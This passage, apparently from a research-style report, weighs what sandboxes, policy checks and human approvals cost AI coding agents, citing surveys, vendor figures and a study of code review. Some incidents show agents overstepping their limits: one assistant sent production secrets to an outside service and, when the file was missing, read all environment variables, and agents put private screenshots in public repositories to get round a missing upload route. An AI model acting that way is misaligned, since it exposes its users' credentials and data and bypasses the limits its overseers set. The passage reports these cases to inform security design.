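Engineers can hide or shorten much of this delay. While the model is still writing its request, *SpecBox* starts the sandbox that the agent will probably need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of small snapshots ready, each containing the software that some of the agents' code needs, because a single snapshot covering everything would load slowly. This cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods, and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3.

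Running many containers takes up little of a large server's memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that 512 containers running at once needed about 100 GB, or 5% of the machine's memory.

The figures from Anthropic and Cursor count interruptions, so they don't show how many tasks fail inside a sandbox, which is harder to measure. *Sandlock* (2026) warns that gVisor can cause trouble for build tools that depend on fine details of the kernel. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default and forbids network requests and changes to the project's version-control folder. The agent can't download a library or commit its work unless somebody relaxes these rules.

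The table adds figures from earlier sections for policy checks and approvals.

| Cost | Sandboxes | Policy checks | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup and upkeep | One command to a month (estimate); no hours given for upkeep | A lot of work to write; no hours given | Almost none |
| Interruptions | 84% fewer prompts (Anthropic); 40% fewer stops (Cursor) | PAuth asked about 29 of 100 tasks in their original wording | 720 per 10,000 actions in OpenAI's illustration |
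| Delay | 25–40 ms for a process; seconds for a container | Under 10 microseconds for Tallam's rules; 3.9 seconds per task for AgenTRIM | However long the person takes |
| Lost tasks | No figure given | 21.6 percentage points for CaMeL's fixed plan | None, if someone answers |

Fixed rules take a lot of work to write but almost no time or compute to run, and the reverse is true of a second model that checks the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't run its classifier on edits inside the project, partly to avoid the delay, although Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the design how long a check takes.

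### What people do when they are in a hurry

The broadest figures on how companies handle these costs come from a survey by 1Password, which sells password managers and access-control tools. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports the answers of 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff. Half the respondents worked in IT or security and half in software development or engineering. The survey ran online from 26 May to 3 June 2026.

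Among the developers, 65% said their employer expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so. Forty percent gave agents persistent access, which nobody revokes when the task ends. Across the whole sample, 41% said that agents reached data the company hadn't approved, and 27% (33% among developers who use agents) reported a security incident or breach from non-human identities with too many privileges.

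Non-human identities include the keys and service accounts of ordinary scripts, so the 27% may include incidents that agents didn't cause. The 41% is the share of employees who reported unapproved access, but many of them were probably guessing, since 71% of respondents said their company couldn't fully see which agents were using credentials. The survey can't show that pressure for speed caused any of the incidents, because it doesn't compare similar companies under different amounts of pressure.

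1Password has a clear interest in the results. Atwell's post ends by promoting the company's access product, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 1Password is building a credential broker for agents. Another 1Password post says that 53% of technical employees give agents overly permissive access, and describes a product that limits access. This doesn't make the answers false, but 1Password also decided which habits counted as "unsecure".

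More respondents reported outages or delays from credential problems, such as expired keys (38%), than reported a breach from excessive privileges, a result less convenient for the survey's sponsor. One network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. Short-lived tokens are safer if stolen, but a company that adopts them without automating their renewal will have more such failures.

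TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases from the security company NordLayer that show how the habits in the survey lead to leaks. In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a settings file that held a GitLab access token, but also production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords.

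Pointing the assistant to that file was safe only if it read nothing but the token. Using an existing file was probably quickest, but creating a separate one containing only a GitLab token with limited permissions would likely have taken just a few more minutes. The assistant eventually noticed what it had done and recommended replacing the credentials.

In the second case, an employee wanted an assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system. The company's MCP connection appeared to block this, so the employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and it did. The block covered only one route to the pages, much like Railway's 48-hour delay. If the employee was entitled to read those pages, an approved read-only connection would have removed the reason for the workaround. If not, Confluence itself should have refused the token.

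NordLayer sells the monitoring product that found both cases, and TechRadar doesn't name the companies. But larger counts show the same pattern. When a Claude Code user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" to avoid further interruptions, the program saves the approved command in a settings file, along with any password in it. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files.

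Agents also find workarounds without being asked. GitHub's website lets people attach screenshots to proposed changes in a private repository, but its command-line tool doesn't. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that agents instead put the screenshots in public repositories and linked to them. Nobody designed this gap as a security control, but it had the same effect as a badly planned one because the agents still had the task and no approved way to finish it.

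### Output doubled and human review fell

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when a company pushes for speed. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant merged pull requests (code changes the company accepted) per engineer per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

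Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase came from changes across the whole company. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they found that AI was associated with an increase of about 1.5 times. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much, so the exact effect is uncertain, and some other methods gave smaller estimates.

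Output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The study is therefore better evidence about AI tools than about pressure from management.

Its findings on review matter more for security. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Review by a second person is a form of separation of privilege, and the company gave up part of it to keep pace with the growth in pull requests.

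The study by He and colleagues didn't measure whether security got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But nobody reverses a change that leaks a key or grants too much access until somebody notices the problem, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. They also treat the result as an upper bound for other firms, because the company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

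*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers mixed evidence that the fall in review isn't limited to one company. It examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

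### Release early, or build the boundary first

People who favour releasing early argue that nobody knows what an agent needs until people use it. Anthropic discovered approval fatigue in Claude Code and the start-up failures of Cowork's virtual machine only after release. OpenClaw's makers went furthest in this direction by giving the agent broad access by default. Another argument for early release comes from He and colleagues, who found that the gain from AI took about nine months of use to reach a doubling. A company that spends those months designing controls loses both the output and the practice it would have gained from using AI.

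People who favour setting boundaries first argue that authority is much easier to grant than to withdraw. OpenClaw's users objected to tighter file access, and Railway kept immediate deletion for the sake of its customers' scripts. Some harm also can't be undone later, such as the leak of a customer list. Jason Meller, a 1Password executive quoted by Help Net Security, describes the usual order of events as "deployment first, governance retrofit, incident, actual policy". Weak security can slow adoption too. In the 1Password survey, 44% of respondents who didn't use agents at work gave security or privacy as a reason, making it the most common one.

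The argument for releasing features early is strong, but it applies only weakly to permissions. PocketOS had a domain-management token that could also delete databases, and it learned nothing useful from that extra access. With a narrow token, it could have started work the same day and learned from any refused request which permission was missing. A company can find out what its agent needs by reading a log of refused requests, without first granting every permission.

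However, each refusal delays somebody, and the Confluence case shows what an impatient employee may do next. Starting with narrow permissions works only if people can get reasonable requests approved quickly. Meller similarly concludes from two decades of security tools that "the secure thing has to become the easy thing". He sells such tools, but the cases in this section support him.

### Does a firm boundary save time?

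Anthropic argues that sandboxes can make work both safer and faster, because the agent no longer has to ask permission for everything it does inside a firm boundary. Cursor gives the same reason in *Agent Sandboxing* for building a sandbox instead of very detailed lists of permitted commands.

The 84% reduction in prompts and the 40% reduction in stops support the claim, but both figures come from companies describing their own products. They also measure different things, and neither shows how much work people finished.

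This example assumes that a developer answers 200 approval prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each. An 84% reduction, the only input that comes from Anthropic and isn't an assumption, would leave 32 prompts. The last two rows subtract the hours spent maintaining the sandbox each month, assuming that one person can maintain it for the whole team.

| | One developer | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|
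| Time on approvals per day, before | 33 min 20 s | 5 h 33 min |
| Time on approvals per day, after | 5 min 20 s | 53 min |
| Saved per day | 28 min | 4 h 40 min |
| Saved per month of 20 working days | 9 h 20 min | 93 h 20 min |
| Net saving with 8 hours of upkeep a month | 1 h 20 min | 85 h 20 min |
| Net saving with 40 hours of upkeep a month | 30 h 40 min lost | 53 h 20 min |

The sandbox easily saves the team more time than it takes up, but it barely does so for one developer, who can lose a day's saving to a single blocked installation that takes half an hour to sort out. *Agentics* estimates that building a service in-house takes a month, or about 160 working hours. The team would recover that time in a little under two months, before counting upkeep, while a developer working alone would need about 17 months.

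The ten-second figure could be too high or too low. Someone with approval fatigue may click in two seconds, and then the sandbox saves each developer less than six minutes a day. But an agent that stops for approval while its user is at lunch loses an hour waiting for a two-second click. For long unattended tasks, this waiting, which the illustration leaves out, probably wastes much more time than the clicking.

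The comparison also assumes that the developer was already answering prompts. Switching them all off, as many Claude Code users do, would save the full 33 minutes a day with no upkeep. A sandbox would save those users no time, so the only argument for it would be the damage it prevents.
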